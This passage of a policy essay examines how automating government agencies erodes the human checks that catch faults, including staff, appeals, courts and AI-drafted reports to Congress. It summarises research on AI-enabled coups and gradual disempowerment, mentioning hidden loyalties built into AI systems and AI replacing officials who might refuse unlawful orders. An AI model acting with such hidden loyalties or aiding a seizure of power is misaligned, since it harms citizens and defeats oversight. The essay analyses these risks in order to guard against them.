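The argument fails mainly because other people often act before the auditors do. In five of the six cases, the first known to notice were staff, lawyers or the affected company, who were already close to the conduct. Treasury staff managed the account, for example, and lawyers in Michigan saw one client after another with the same complaint.

Reporters were also quick, but they depended partly on agency staff. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) relied on an internal State Department document and a person who spoke anonymously about the old model's training data.

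Complaints and appeals are less dependable, because most people do not file them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted appeals in only about 7 percent of the fraud cases from the 22 months its software was in use, yet it later reversed most of the findings that nobody had appealed. An agency should not take a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are correct.

Automation could weaken appeals further if the same model decides both the claim and the appeal, because it may misread the lease twice. The reversal rate would then fall, and a manager might mistake this for an improvement. The agency could avoid the problem by having people decide at least a random sample of appeals without seeing the model's answer.

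Courts depend on someone who knows about the harm and can afford to sue. Anthropic went to court within ten days of the order. Michigan's claimants needed 18 months, even with the help of a university clinic and other advocates.

### Fewer people inside the agency

Two papers from 2025 consider what happens when governments no longer need as many people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states and economies have served human interests partly because they depend on human labor and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that labor, people could lose influence over these institutions without anyone seizing power. A government that no longer relies on its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to listen to them.

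In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about deliberate seizures of power. A leader who wants to take over a country has usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to the leader would remove that obstacle. The paper also warns that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve the public.

Both papers are about far larger dangers than wrongly refused benefits, and a deliberate seizure of power is different from drift. But the clerk who might refuse an unlawful order is often the same person who would notice a strange pattern in the claims, so an agency that replaces the clerk with AI loses both checks.

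A simple calculation shows how much the second one could matter. Suppose people see *n* wrongly refused claims a day, and each time there is a chance *p* that they recognize and report the fault. If the chances are independent and small, the expected time to the first report is about

1/(*np*) days.

If people handle 100 wrong refusals a day and have a one in 1,000 chance of recognizing the fault in each, someone would report it after about 10 days. If AI decides the claims and people see only 2 percent of them, the wait rises to about 500 days. Reviewers would need a one in 20 chance of recognizing the fault, 50 times the original chance, to bring the wait back to 10 days. Experienced staff who look for errors and have time to read the file may manage that, but someone rushing to approve a queue of cases is unlikely to.

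The cases also give reasons not to idealize human staff. Michigan reversed 44 percent of its investigators' unappealed fraud findings, and there is no sign that Australia's officers pointed out the missing step after the law changed. Keeping people in the process is not enough if they have no reason to question the software or no way to overrule it.

AI could also take over some of the checking. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to act illegally, even for the officials they serve. Davidson and colleagues favor similar limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests in institutions that move too fast for humans.

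This approach might have worked well in Australia. An AI agent instructed to compare the amended law with the software could have pointed out the missing step. It would have needed permission to report this to someone outside the team that ran the system, such as the Ombudsman. It would probably also have raised many questions with routine answers, and someone would have had to read them.

An AI checker is less useful if it has the same fault as the system it checks. If one model misreads a lease, a second copy of it will probably do the same. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but the agency should test whether it does on real claims before relying on it. The agency should also keep the checker's instructions away from the managers whose work it examines, because they could make the checker less strict.

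US agencies are still a long way from running without staff, so there is time to preserve these checks. This is probably easiest before an agency removes the people. A claims office that plans to replace 100 staff could first record how many faults they report in a year, how they find them and whom they tell, so that it knows which checks the new system has to take over.

### When the agency's AI writes the report

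Congress also learns about agencies from the agencies' own reports. The Pentagon had to send Congress 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). Pentagon staff now draft some of these reports with GenAI.mil.

In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a yearly report that would take staff 200 hours but that AI could help them finish in five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, recalled asking a short-staffed team to try AI. A week later, the team told him the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the earlier ones.

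These reports might well be better than those written by employees, since a tired employee copying figures from last year's version also makes mistakes. But The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has published no error rates or quality assessments for the platform. The article described the risk as relatively low because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic.

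That depends on how much time the reviewer has. If a report contains 150 figures, five hours allows two minutes for each, with no time left to read the text. Under the old method, staff did not spend all 200 hours checking, but they had many chances to notice a number that looked wrong. All 1,400 reports would occupy about 135 people full time at 200 hours each, compared with three or four people at five hours each.

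Omissions are harder to catch than wrong figures, because a reviewer sees only what is in the draft. Suppose the claims agency's AI writes the agency's annual report during the year of the misread leases. It might correctly state that refusals for missing proof of address had risen by a fifth. Unless someone asked why, Congress would conclude that more applicants had failed to send their documents. The AI would not have to hide anything, since that conclusion would be true by its own reading of the leases.

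Australia has already had an oversight report with AI errors in it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's 2025 review of the benefits system cited works that did not exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and it agreed to refund part of its fee. The recommendations did not change. Rudge found the errors within weeks of publication because the report was public and he knew the literature it cited. A report that goes only to a congressional committee may never be read by someone who knows the literature that well.

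An agency can make its AI-written reports easier to check by taking figures directly from its logs instead of from documents the AI has summarized, attaching the source of each figure, and letting GAO compare a random sample with the original records. A different team, or at least a different model, should look for what the draft leaves out.

Congress could also ask agencies to use some of the saved time to report more often. If a yearly report really takes five hours instead of 200, monthly reports would take 60 hours a year. A fault could then be reported within weeks, but only if the report included the figures that reveal it.
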